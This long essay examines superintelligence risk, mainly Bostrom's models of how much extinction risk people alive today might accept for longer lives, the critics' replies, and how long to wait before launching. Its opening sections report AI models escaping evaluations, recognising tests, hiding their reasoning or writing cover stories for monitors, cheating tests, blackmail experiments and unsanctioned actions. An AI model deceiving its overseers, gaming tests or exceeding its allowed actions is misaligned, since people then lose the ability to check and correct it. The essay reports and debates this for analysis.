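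In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some evaluations after their models escaped, Fortune (2026) reported. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because of its hacking ability, while Anthropic published a report concluding that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards described there, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In the story of Sable, by contrast, the developers do no real safety testing, and no one suspects an AI even after it starts a plague.

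But the tests are becoming less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers altered a test model's internal workings to make it act as if nobody were evaluating it, it became more misaligned. Developers have also relied on reading the reasoning that models write out before they act, but Mills's sources said the most advanced unreleased models sometimes hide this reasoning entirely or write a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. One cause may be training that rewards a model for passing tests, since a more capable model is better at finding ways to cheat.

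Companies also sometimes give a model important work before establishing that it is reliable. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described a model that Anthropic had no plans to release but already used heavily for coding and other work internally. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Terrorists can't use an internal model, but it may be helping to write the software that trains its successor.

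According to Mills, many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believe that their strongest models can be safely released, and some want to stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous, and others inside the companies think the problems are fixable. Jordan dismisses the alarm as coming from naive 25-year-olds who have never built real products. But Marks said that more senior employees are more concerned, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at maximum speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

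### What today's models can't show

All this evidence comes from systems that could not have taken over the world. MIRI compares testing them to giving someone power in a board game and watching to see whether they would abuse power in real life. A model that hid its intentions until it could act on them would pass these tests, just as a safe model would.

Bad behaviour is also hard to extrapolate. Some of today's failures may come from confusion, so a more capable model might understand its instructions better and break fewer rules, or it might break just as many and hide it. The blackmail experiments and the 19 unsanctioned actions show that companies can't yet reliably control the systems they have, but not that a superintelligence would want to harm anyone.

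Narayanan and Kapoor compare the risk of catastrophic misalignment to the risk from an asteroid called YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but further measurements ruled out an impact. Research might likewise show that the risk of catastrophic misalignment is zero. However, astronomers could measure YR4 from a safe distance, while the most informative test of a superintelligence would be to build one.

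Amodei hopes to avoid that by looking inside models. Researchers can now identify tens of millions of patterns in Claude that correspond to concepts people understand, and can change its behaviour by activating some of them. In principle, this could reveal what a model would do in a situation too dangerous to test. MIRI doubts that it will be enough, because the planning that makes an AI useful also makes it dangerous, so there is no separate "bad" part to find and remove.

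### Amodei's case for both

*The Adolescence of Technology* treats misalignment as one of five risks. The others are misuse by people who want to cause destruction, misuse by people who want to rule, economic upheaval, and the side effects of very rapid change. Amodei thinks misalignment is possible but not inevitable. He thinks humanity can overcome the risks if it acts decisively and carefully, and that a "hugely better world" would follow.

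He also sees that guarding against one danger can make another worse. Building AI slowly would leave more time to make it safe, but a dictatorship might then build it first. In January he therefore called substantially slowing the technology untenable. But by July he had joined more than 1,000 AI workers in asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief.

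Amodei hopes AI will help people live longer and become more intelligent, but his essay also lists both changes as risky side effects. Efforts to make people more intelligent might leave them less stable or hungrier for power. Society would also have only a few years to adjust to changes that might otherwise have taken a century.

The essay is less specific about the size of the total risk. Amodei calls humanity's odds "good" and misalignment "a real risk with a measurable probability of happening". Both descriptions would fit a 2% or a 20% chance of catastrophe, and anyone deciding whether the cures are worth the risk would need to know which he meant.

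## How much risk would longer lives justify for people alive today?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks what risk of extinction people alive today should accept for longer and better lives, leaving aside everyone who might be born later. His simplest calculation, which assumes that people care only about their average number of remaining years, puts the limit at 97%. He doesn't recommend accepting such a risk, and has said that calling it "acceptable" could be highly misleading.

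### The surgery analogy

Some critics compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without a bypass operation, the patient can expect to live for several more months, while the daily risk of a fatal heart attack slowly rises. The operation might kill the patient at once, but success would bring many healthy years. Bostrom answers the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book by saying that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He argues that a roulette player could put the gun down and be safe, whereas everyone now alive will die within decades if superintelligence isn't built.

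Comparing the launch of a superintelligence to heart surgery raises the right questions, such as how long the patient would live without surgery and whether a better surgeon might come along. But a heart surgeon can estimate the risk of death from thousands of earlier operations, and nobody has launched a superintelligence before. The heart patient also has only months to live, while the average living person has about 40 years. A closer comparison would be a healthy 33-year-old considering an operation that might stop them ageing. Even this comparison leaves out the risk to other people, since the patient's children would survive a failed operation but might not survive a failed launch of superintelligence.

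Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares companies that release ever more capable AI products to a taxi driver who asks a family whether he should jump a drawbridge that has started to open. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, acknowledges that AI could do far more good than saving five minutes. He thinks the case for restraint is still stronger with AI, because billions of lives are at stake, nobody knows the odds and the companies, unlike the driver, don't ask permission.

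The taxi story is a good argument against taking deadly risks for trivial gains, but it doesn't answer Bostrom. A passenger with 40 years left who takes a 1% risk of death loses about five months of life on average, which is far more than five minutes and far less than a thousand years.

### Launch or never

Bostrom's first model has only two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. If it is never launched, the average person lives another 40 years. If the launch succeeds, medicine permanently gives everyone a healthy young adult's risk of death, which means a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once.

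If the chance of failure is *x*, launching gives an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years as long as *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. At a risk of exactly 97%, people would have a 3% chance of 1,400 years, or 42 years on average.

The general version also allows for changes in the quality of life. Launching raises the average number of quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs) if

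*x* < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

In the formula, m0 is the yearly mortality hazard without superintelligence, and m1 is the hazard after a successful launch. The weights q0 and q1 measure the quality of a year of life before and after the launch. If the hazard is constant, life expectancy is one divided by it, so m0 is 2.5% and m1 is about 0.07%. A person can therefore expect q0/m0 QALYs without a launch and (1 − *x*) × q1/m1 with one. Requiring the second amount to exceed the first gives the formula.

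The limit would rise from 97.1% to 98.6% if life after the launch were twice as good, and to 99.7% if it were ten times as good. Quality matters much more when the gain in years is small. Bostrom also considers a case in which success adds only 20 years, for a total of 60. The limit is then 1 − 40/60, or 33%, if life is no better than before, 67% if it is twice as good, and 93% if it is ten times as good.

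Large quality weights are suspect because the same formula implies that someone should accept a 90% chance of immediate death to make their life ten times as good, even if it would be no longer than before. People who say their lives could be ten times better rarely mean that they would take such a risk.

The limit therefore depends heavily on what superintelligence could do for medicine. In the table, the limits for 60 and 1,400 years are Bostrom's own. The others come from applying his formula to smaller gains, assuming no change in quality of life. The third-last row uses the Gompertz curve, and the second-last uses Amodei's hope for a doubled lifespan.

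| What success brings | Average years left afterwards | Highest risk that still raises the average |
|---|---|---|
| A cure for cancer only | 43 | 7% |
| 20 more years | 60 | 33% |
| Three-quarters fewer deaths at every age | 56 | 29% |
| A typical lifespan of 150 | 117 | 66% |
| A young adult's death rate for good | 1,400 | 97% |

The model also assumes that success brings the treatment to everyone immediately. But a safe launch might fail to end ageing, or treatments might come too late or cost too much for most people now alive. Suppose that after a safe launch, a typical person had only a 10% chance of getting the 1,400 years and otherwise lived another 40. The average after success would be 176 years, and the limit would be 77%. With a 1% chance, the limit would still be 25%, which is an enormous risk to take for a cure that people would almost certainly never get. The average alone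 is not a reliable guide here, because a tiny chance of a huge gain can dominate it.

Bostrom's limit applies to extinction, and he points out that a misaligned AI might not kill everyone. On his assumptions, the tolerable chance of misalignment could therefore exceed 97%, and plausibly reach 100%. Some of his critics draw the opposite conclusion, because they worry that survivors might live in permanent servitude to an AI or to whoever controlled it. The model leaves this out because its worst outcome is death. A 10% chance of 1,400 years as bad as ordinary years are good would cancel out a 10% chance of 1,400 good years.

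### How risk aversion lowers the limit

Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them on the spot, although accepting would leave their average remaining years unchanged. One explanation is that extra years have diminishing returns, so a person with 40 years left may value another 40 less than the first 40.

Economists often describe such preferences with a power function, in which *t* years of life are worth *t* raised to the power 1 − γ. The curvature, γ, measures risk aversion. When γ is zero, every year counts equally, and at higher values each further year adds less. Bostrom uses a middle value of 0.26 and a high value of 0.35, both taken from health economists' studies of how people value lives of different lengths. He uses them to model when to launch, but they also apply easily to the choice between launching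 now and never launching.

In a simple case, a person chooses between a certain 40 years of life and a gamble that brings either 1,400 years or immediate death, which counts as zero. The longer life is 35 times as long, but with a curvature of 0.26, which makes each added year worth less than the one before, it is worth only 35^0.74, or about 13.9, times as much. The gamble is then worthwhile if the chance of survival is above 1/13.9, or about 7%. The highest acceptable risk of death therefore falls from 97%, when all years count equally, to 93%. With a curvature of 0.35, it is 90%.

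Such modest risk aversion hardly changes the answer, but many people are much more risk-averse. Someone with a curvature of 0.26 would accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining life from 40 years to 80, which is only slightly less risk than in the coin toss. Someone who would accept at most about a 10% risk for the same gain has a curvature of 0.85. The table gives the highest chance of immediate death that each person would accept. In the last column, people who survive the launch have only a 10% chance of 1,400 years of remaining life, and otherwise have the usual 40.

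| Curvature | 60 years instead of 40 | 80 years instead of 40 | 1,400 years instead of 40 | A 10% chance of 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 50% | 97% | 77% |
| 0.26 | 26% | 40% | 93% | 56% |
| 0.35 | 23% | 36% | 90% | 48% |
| 0.85 | 6% | 10% | 41% | 7% |

The cautious person in the bottom row would still accept a 41% chance of death for a certain 1,400 years, because 1,400 years is a little more than five doublings of 40 and this person would accept a 10% risk for each doubling. If the cure is doubtful, the limit falls to 7%. Doubt about the cure and dislike of risk therefore lower the acceptable risk much more together than either does alone.

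It isn't clear which row best describes people's attitudes to lives of a thousand years. Health economists have estimated curvature for lifespans of ordinary length, and the power function extends that pattern to much longer ones. The function also breaks down at a curvature of 1 or more, where immediate death becomes infinitely bad and no gain could justify even the smallest risk of it, although people accept such risks for ordinary gains when they drive to work.

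Impatience also lowers the limit. Some of Bostrom's models include a pure time preference of 3% a year, meaning that people care less about a year of life simply because it comes later. A year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today. At that rate, the 40 years are worth about 18 and the 1,400 only about 33, so the limit falls to 44%. Adding a curvature of 0.26 brings it down to 35%. Anyone who discounts at an ordinary rate should therefore find the promise of 1,400 years much less persuasive, though many philosophers think it irrational to care less about one's future merely because it is distant.

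### Killing 97% so that 3% can live

In a footnote, Bostrom explains that the risk in his model can also stand for the share of the population that a launch would kill on average. One critic of the paper applied this to a case in which superintelligence would certainly kill 97% of people (about 7.8 billion) and give the other 3% (about 240 million) 1,400 years each. The average is again 42 years, which is better than 40, so the launch would be worthwhile by the model's standard.

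Most people would find this massacre monstrous. The critic then argued that the original gamble is worse, because the 3% certain to survive the massacre can have children and carry on human culture, while a 97% chance of everyone dying together most likely ends humanity. So anyone who cares even slightly about what happens after their own death should prefer the massacre to the gamble, and anyone who rejects the massacre should also reject the gamble.

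Bostrom replied that the model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and that it leaves out diminishing returns and how benefits are distributed. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same. He added that the massacre would leave some people with centuries of life and others with none, which matters to anyone who cares about equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

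The first reply is correct, but the more elaborate models have the same problem. With a curvature of 0.26, the limit is 93% instead of 97%, so the reasoning would still allow a launch that killed 92% of people. The distinction between killing and allowing people to die is also doubtful here, because a company that launches a system it expects to kill everyone is doing much more than allowing deaths. The two cases do differ on equality, but that is a strange reason to favour the gamble, since a bad outcome would avoid inequality only by leaving nobody alive.

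The objection shows that a higher average isn't enough to justify imposing a risk on other people, but not that every such risk is wrong. Many people would accept a new vaccine that saved millions of lives and killed a handful of people nobody could identify in advance.

### What people want besides more years

Many people also want their children to live happily, and would hate the thought of the world ending even after their own deaths. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper, points out that having children is a partial hedge against one's own death but not against extinction. A parent who dies in an extinction loses both their own remaining years and the family that would have outlived them.

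Bostrom thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because an old woman might want a slower launch for her grandchildren's sake while they might want a faster one for hers. This is reasonable when everyone involved is already alive, but it doesn't cover the wish for humanity to continue, which he agrees would need a separate analysis. Critics also mentioned the wish to live in a world one understands. Bostrom answered that most people already don't understand the technology they use, and that AI might help by explaining things better.

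Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that the model describes real people. He thinks an average person, asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would be baffled rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. A supporter of the model could say that people are confused and would want the gamble if they thought clearly. Häggström calls this paternalism, and refuses to accept it when the result is a 95% chance that everyone dies.

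His guess is plausible, but a person's first reaction to such a strange question is weak evidence of what they would want after thinking about it. People with terminal illnesses often answer questions about risky treatment differently from healthy people.

Another critic asked what would have happened if earlier generations, who also faced death and sometimes hoped for an elixir of life, had reasoned this way. Suppose a medieval king believed that a dangerous experiment had a 0.1% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life. If people otherwise had 40 years left, then under the simple model he could accept a risk of extinction of about 3%. If each generation took such a gamble, humanity would probably die out within 21 generations. Bostrom's defenders can reply that superintelligence offers a much better chance than alchemy did. But the example shows why the quality of the evidence for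 a cure matters, and why a rule that makes sense for one generation can be terrible if every generation follows it.

### The case for taking the paper seriously

One defender of the paper wrote that the billions who could benefit from faster medical progress are real people, including the parents of the paper's readers. He argued that most people already care much more about the living than about distant descendants. They are having fewer children, and their politics is mostly about the present. He also cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, whose respondents didn't regard extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. But more of them did when prompted to think about the long-term consequences, so the survey doesn't clearly support either side.

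Many thoughtful people hold the person-affecting view because they believe morality is about helping people who exist, not creating more happy ones. The view counts the interests of eight billion people equally, so it is not selfish, and some critics were unfair to call it sociopathic. A better criticism is that Bostrom combines it with a very thin account of what is good for people, in which only the length and quality of their lives count.

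The same defender argued that anyone who prevents a cure harms the patients who then die. A critic answered that patients can sue a factory whose pollution gave them cancer, but not a scientist who retired a year before finding the cure. Failing to help someone is usually less serious than harming them. The defender replied that a government that forcibly stops companies from developing a cure is like a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating, and the critic agreed that the gunman harms the patient. This comparison gives some reason to oppose a ban, which does stop other people from helping, but no reason to object to a company that decides not to launch. The defender also acknowledged that his support for faster AI depends largely on his belief that the risk is low, so he was not defending a gamble with a risk anywhere near 97%.

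Bostrom treats the person-affecting view as one member of a "moral parliament", in which a person who is unsure about ethics gives weight to several theories. He doesn't claim that the view is correct. Philosophers commonly work out what a single theory implies, and his earlier work did this for the impersonal view.

Critics fear that people will quote the result without these qualifications. Häggström calls the restriction to people now alive "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown conclusions that others will read as advice. He says the thought of the paper reaching policymakers gives him nightmares. Bostrom said he had no particular talent for staying on message, and conceded that people might well misuse the paper.

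The paper's wording does invite this. Its abstract, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted in February 2026, says that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". The sentence before that mentions the person-affecting stance, but many readers won't know how much that stance leaves out. The paper's conclusion does say that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

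### Who would have to agree?

A heart patient can refuse an operation, but Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent to the risk of building superintelligence. Häggström calls this omission a sign of a "shockingly elitist mindset" and wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds it.

Häggström argues for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He doesn't ask for everyone's agreement because he thinks the medical rule of informed consent fits large engineering projects badly. If each person could veto a project that affected everyone, almost no such project could go ahead. But if some people can't opt out, they haven't given informed consent in the medical sense. He said in 2025 that nothing like the collective consent he argues for existed.

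Another critic complained that the paper treats a social planner as the one who decides about the surgery. Bostrom replied that a patient may make the final decision and still want someone to analyse the options first. He also expects the real decision to come from a process that is neither ideal nor fully legitimate, so he thinks it is useful to know which way to push. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but not of the surgery analogy, which is persuasive partly because people imagine a patient who has chosen the risk.

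Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that imposing some risk on others can't be wrong in itself, because people who drive to work might run someone over and people who chat with a friend might pass on the flu. Häggström agrees that zero risk is impossible, and says he would not object to a traffic manoeuvre with a 1 in 10^30 chance of killing him. But ordinary drivers impose very small risks on one another, and all of them benefit from being allowed to drive. A few companies that impose a 10% risk of death on eight billion people are in a very different position, even if they hope to share the benefits.

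Once both sides accept some risk, they have to say how much. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested the term "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk a person would accept in exchange for AI. He put his own at 2%, reasoning that AI might protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström doesn't give his own number but says it is far below the current risk, which he puts in double digits.

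He also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If each release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. Bostrom avoids this mistake by treating the launch as a single event, though he acknowledges that superintelligence may arrive through many small steps. Any limit has to apply to the combined risk of those steps.

A vote could also let a majority impose the gamble on a minority who opposed it, or keep dying people from getting a treatment they would have risked everything for. Young children, who have the most years to lose, couldn't vote.

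### Why the old and the young might disagree

Individuals differ widely from the average of 40 years. Bostrom argues that the old and the sick should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have fewer years to lose and less time to wait. He argues the same for people whose lives are poor or miserable, since success could improve their lives more. These are claims about people's narrow self-interest, and he notes that their actual opinions may differ.

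If success brought everyone 1,400 years, age would make little difference to whether people should accept the gamble. A man of 80 with ten years left would gain on average at any risk below 99.3%, and a man of 30 with 50 years left would gain at any risk below 96.4%. If success added only 20 years, the limits would differ much more, at 67% for the older man and 29% for the younger one. For someone with a year to live, the limit would be 95%.

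Young and old people would disagree most about whether to wait, even if they agreed on every fact. Suppose a launch today had a 20% chance of killing everyone, and ten more years of safety research would halve that risk. On the Gompertz curve for American men, a 30-year-old has a 99% chance of surviving the ten years, so waiting would raise his chance of reaching the new era from 80% to 89%. An 80-year-old has only about a 45% chance of living another ten years, so waiting would cut his chance from 80% to about 40%.

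This conflict depends on treatments that can make old people young again. If medicine could stop ageing but not reverse it, the young would have more reason than the old to accept the risk from AI. The 80-year-old would keep his present risk of death and live about 19 more years instead of ten, so he should accept a risk from AI of at most about 50%. The 30-year-old would keep a young man's risk of death and gain more than a thousand years, so his limit would still be about 96%.

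### Should the worst off come first?

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that it favours launching advanced AI earlier, since the people who would gain most tend to be old, sick or poor.

Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, even when diminishing returns play no role. A hundred dollars usually does more good for a poor woman than for a rich one. But suppose the rich woman has run out of cash and urgently needs a taxi, and the money would help both equally. A prioritarian would still give it to the poor woman, because she is worse off overall. In the same way, an extra year of life might deserve more weight if it goes to someone who would otherwise have a short life.

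Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left to lose on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger. The gap in life expectancy at birth between the richest and poorest countries can exceed 25 years. The gap in average remaining years among the people now living there is considerably smaller, but it still exists.

It is less obvious whether old people count as badly off, since they have few years left but have already had many. Bostrom rejects the idea that people deserve less help just because they have already lived longer. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill both at 30, and only enough medicine to let one of them live to 50. He thinks the child doesn't have the stronger claim, because without the medicine both would live equally long.

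Bostrom therefore finds it more plausible to compare total lifespans. In rich countries, people now around 80 may have the shortest expected lifespans, because younger people can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress and people over 100 have already lived longer than most children will. Giving priority to people with shorter lives would again favour haste. In poor countries, where many infants die, he says it isn't obvious whether the young or the old do worse.

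This argument ranks people by how they would fare without superintelligence. If one ranks them by how their lives actually turn out, giving priority to the worst off can favour caution instead. A newborn who died in an AI catastrophe would have had one of the shortest lives, so this view could give great weight to preventing that death. The argument also assumes that treatments would reach the poor. If the rich got them first, poor people would face the same risk of extinction for a smaller or later benefit.

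The "full cup" view would justify less risk. It holds that dying before about 70 is bad but that living much longer adds little, as if a person were a cup that could hold only so much life. Bostrom distinguishes it from the "fair innings" view in medical ethics, which is mainly about fairness and holds that people who die early have missed out on the normal share of years. If people normally lived to 500, that fair share would rise, but the limit in the full cup view would stay the same.

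The acceptable risk would be much lower if years after 70 counted for nothing, as on the full cup view. At American death rates, a 30-year-old man can already expect to live about 37.6 of the 40 years before he turns 70. If he kept a young adult's death rate permanently, he could expect to live about 39.4 of them. He should therefore accept a risk of at most about 5% if life became no better, or about 52% if it became twice as good. A man over 70 would have almost nothing to gain or lose, so policy would mainly protect the young.

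Bostrom thinks the view confuses age with the troubles that now come with it. Old people often suffer from pain, illness and loneliness, so many understandably don't want decades more of the same. He sees no reason why a healthy, vigorous person with friends and plans should stop benefiting from life at 70.

He also cites a 1998 study that asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year they would give up to spend the rest in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up at most a month. People who made decisions on the patients' behalf underestimated how much they wanted to keep their time. Patients who were still alive a year later were even less willing to give it up.

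This is good evidence that old people value being alive, even in poor health. It is weaker evidence about very long lives, since a person can badly want another year at 80 without wanting another thousand. It also doesn't show that people would gamble for more life, since patients who would give up no more than a month for excellent health might be just as unwilling to risk the whole year.

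## Could waiting, or narrower AI, bring the cures at less risk?

People could wait to launch superintelligence while researchers make it safer, or try to get the cures from less dangerous kinds of AI. Either would take time, and people would go on dying of old age and disease in the meantime. Most of Bostrom's paper is about how long a wait would still be good for people alive today, given those deaths.

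### How long to wait

In his basic timing model, people again have an average of 40 years left without a launch (a 2.5% chance of dying each year) and 1,400 years after a successful one. The risk that a launch would kill everyone starts at some level and shrinks by a fixed proportion each year as safety research advances. Anyone who waits could die before the launch or be killed by it. The best launch date is the one that gives the longest average life.

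Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year cuts it to 45%. About 2.5% of people die during that year, but a person's chance of living to see a successful launch still rises from 50% to 53.6%. The table continues the calculation.

| Years waited | Chance of being alive at launch | Risk at launch | Chance of living through a successful launch |
|---|---|---|---|
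| 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 98% | 45% | 54% |
| 5 | 88% | 30% | 62% |
| 9.4 | 79% | 19% | 64% |
| 20 | 61% | 6% | 57% |
| 40 | 37% | 0.7% | 37% |

The best wait is 9.4 years, which raises the average remaining life from 700 years to about 910. After that, another year of research would remove slightly less than two percentage points of risk, and the deaths during that year would lower the average slightly more than the reduced risk would raise it.

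Bostrom's formula for the best date can be rearranged into a simple rule, which is to launch once the risk is no higher than

(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

As before, m0 and m1 are the hazards before and after the launch, and r is the rate at which the risk falls (0.105 for a fall of 10% a year). In the example, the rule gives a risk level of 18.6%. The starting risk isn't part of the rule, so a higher one only means a longer wait. From 99%, the risk would take 15.9 years to fall to 18.6%. Because the rule sets a level of risk and not a date, people who redo the calculation next year will find they have one year less to wait.

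The next table lists some of the waits in Bostrom's results and the risk at which the rule allows a launch. It shows 31.4 years where his table has 14.3 because a reader recalculated the figure and found a misprint.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk is below | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31.4 years |
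| 10% | 19% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, a year's wait removes half a percentage point of risk, but the deaths during that year outweigh a full point. If it falls by 99% a year, researchers have done nearly all the useful work within months. Rates between these extremes justify the longest waits. The two early launches carry very different risks of extinction, 50% in the first case and 0.5% in the second.

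Valuing future years less usually lengthens the best wait before a launch. A discount rate of 3% a year removes most of the value of the centuries after a launch but barely reduces the weight of the risk of dying soon. In the example, it raises the best wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. With safety progress of 1% a year, the best wait rises from zero to 29 years.

The effect reverses if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, because impatient people don't want to put off the better life. If life after the launch would be twice as good, the best wait is 7.7 years at a discount rate of 1.5% and 6.7 years at 3%. Adding moderate risk aversion at the 3% rate raises the wait to 8.4 years, with a risk at launch of about 21%.

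The model's weakest assumption is a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. This gives the right average remaining life, 40 years, but puts far too many of the deaths in the near future. Only about 0.8% of the world's people die each year, because most are not yet old. At that rate, the rule would delay launch for nearly 20 years, until the risk had fallen to about 6%. The right delay is somewhat shorter, because the death rate would climb as today's population aged, but the model still greatly exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay.

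A modest sacrifice would also greatly reduce the risk. One reader reran the model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk started at 20% and fell by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. Their average remaining life would drop from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch would drop from nearly 19% to about 6%.

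The limit is much stricter if the aim is to keep humanity going, because individual deaths then don't count against waiting. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) counts only the chance that something other than AI wipes out humanity first. If that chance is 0.1% a year and the risk from AI falls by a tenth each year, people should wait until the risk from AI is about 1%. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guessed that the risk from launching then would have been 50% and that each year of research would remove about one percentage point. On those figures, delay reduces the total risk unless other dangers add more than about 1% a year. Natural disasters such as asteroid strikes add only about 0.0001% a year, so whether delay reduces the total risk depends on dangers such as engineered pandemics.

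### Pausing once AGI exists

Bostrom doubts that safety research would advance at a constant pace. Before AGI exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can study it directly, watch how it fails under controlled conditions and use it in their work. He therefore divides the time before launch into two phases, one before AGI exists and one after.

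In his examples, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months of the second phase, by 25% over the next year, by 5% or 10% a year for the five years after that, and by 2% a year from then on. The risk therefore falls by 30% in the first 3.6 months, as much as it would in seven years at 5% a year. After 1.3 years it has almost halved.

If AGI already existed, the best pause would be 3.6 months from a starting risk of 5% and 1.3 years from 50%. From 80%, with the slower of the two later rates, it would be 6.3 years. These three figures recur throughout the results because each marks the end of a stage. People stop waiting when progress slows, so the length of the pause mostly reflects how long Bostrom assumes the fast stages will last. A short pause also doesn't make the launch safe, since a 50% risk would still be 26% after 1.3 years.

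He also considers the case where people can choose how quickly they reach AGI. He advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means hurrying to AGI and then pausing before using it widely. In one example, AGI would normally take ten years, and the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year until AGI arrives. The best plan in his model is to get AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch with a risk of 26%. If people took the full ten years and then paused for 1.3 years, the risk would be 16%.

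Hurrying looks better here largely because Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year is too high. At that rate, leaving impatience aside, a person has a 72% chance of living through a successful launch on the fast route and a 64% chance on the slow one. At the actual rate of about 0.8%, the slow route is better, with a 77% chance compared with 73% on the fast one.

A late pause also requires people to keep the finished system under control while they study it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty written at MIRI, that waiting until then would be too late. Nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous, and once a dangerous one exists, governments have to control how people use it as well as how they train new ones. They also doubt that early AGIs would help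 much with safety research. Weak ones might not be able to solve the problem, and stronger ones might themselves be misaligned. If so, the burst of progress that Bostrom expects might never come.

### Letting tests decide

In another version of the model, people don't know how dangerous AGI is when it arrives. The risk could be any of seven levels from 1% to 99%, all equally likely, which makes the average 50%. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the risk, so a system with a 30% risk fails 30% of the time. Such tests are good at exposing a very dangerous system but barely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

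If AGI already existed, the first test would come after about ten weeks, when the average risk had fallen to 40%. Passing would lower the estimate to 24%, and failing would raise it to 64%. People would launch after enough good results and keep working after bad ones. In the first of Bostrom's eight scenarios, the wait averages 1.4 years if the system's initial risk was really 1%, and 8.9 years if it was 99%.

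In that scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years under the best fixed pause to about 5, and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In the second scenario, where later safety research goes faster, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. People do better on average with testing in all eight scenarios, though sometimes only slightly.

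These tests are weak, but the systems in the model can't recognise and cheat on them, whereas real systems might. Bostrom adds that testing is much less useful if the people in charge won't change their plans in response to the results.

### Could narrower AI cut deaths first?

If medicine lowered the death rate without superintelligence, fewer people would die during the wait. The table applies the basic model to the earlier example, in which the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

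| Average years left without superintelligence | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 40, as now | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 43, with cancer cured | 10 years | 18% |
| 80 | 15 years | 10% |
| 400 | 32 years | 1.7% |
| 1,400 | Until no risk remains | 0% |

A cure for cancer would justify only about seven more months of waiting. Medicine would have to slow ageing itself for people to lose little by waiting a long time. If medicine gave everyone a young adult's death rate, superintelligence could add no further years in this model, so people who cared only about how long they lived should accept no risk.

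Bostrom's own result is less dramatic, because he also discounts future years and assumes that life after a launch would be twice as good. He supposes that the death rate drops to a young adult's level just as AGI arrives. In his first scenario, this drop lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3 if the risk starts at 50%, and from 6.3 years to 18 if it starts at 80%. Halving the discount rate to 1.5% lengthens the pauses further, to about 15 and 34 years.

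People might accept a longer wait before launching advanced AI even if a cure didn't exist yet, as long as they expected one soon. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that medicine will slow age-related decline by 90% within five years. They might then delay the launch for 50 years, because about as many people would die during that wait as during a wait of less than ten years today.

Supporters of "tool AI" want AI that people direct at particular problems, and oppose building systems that can do everything and act on their own. A tool could be broader than narrow AI as long as people stayed in control of it. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, two founders of the Future of Life Institute, are prominent supporters. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) argues for closing the path to AGI and superintelligence and building tool AI instead.

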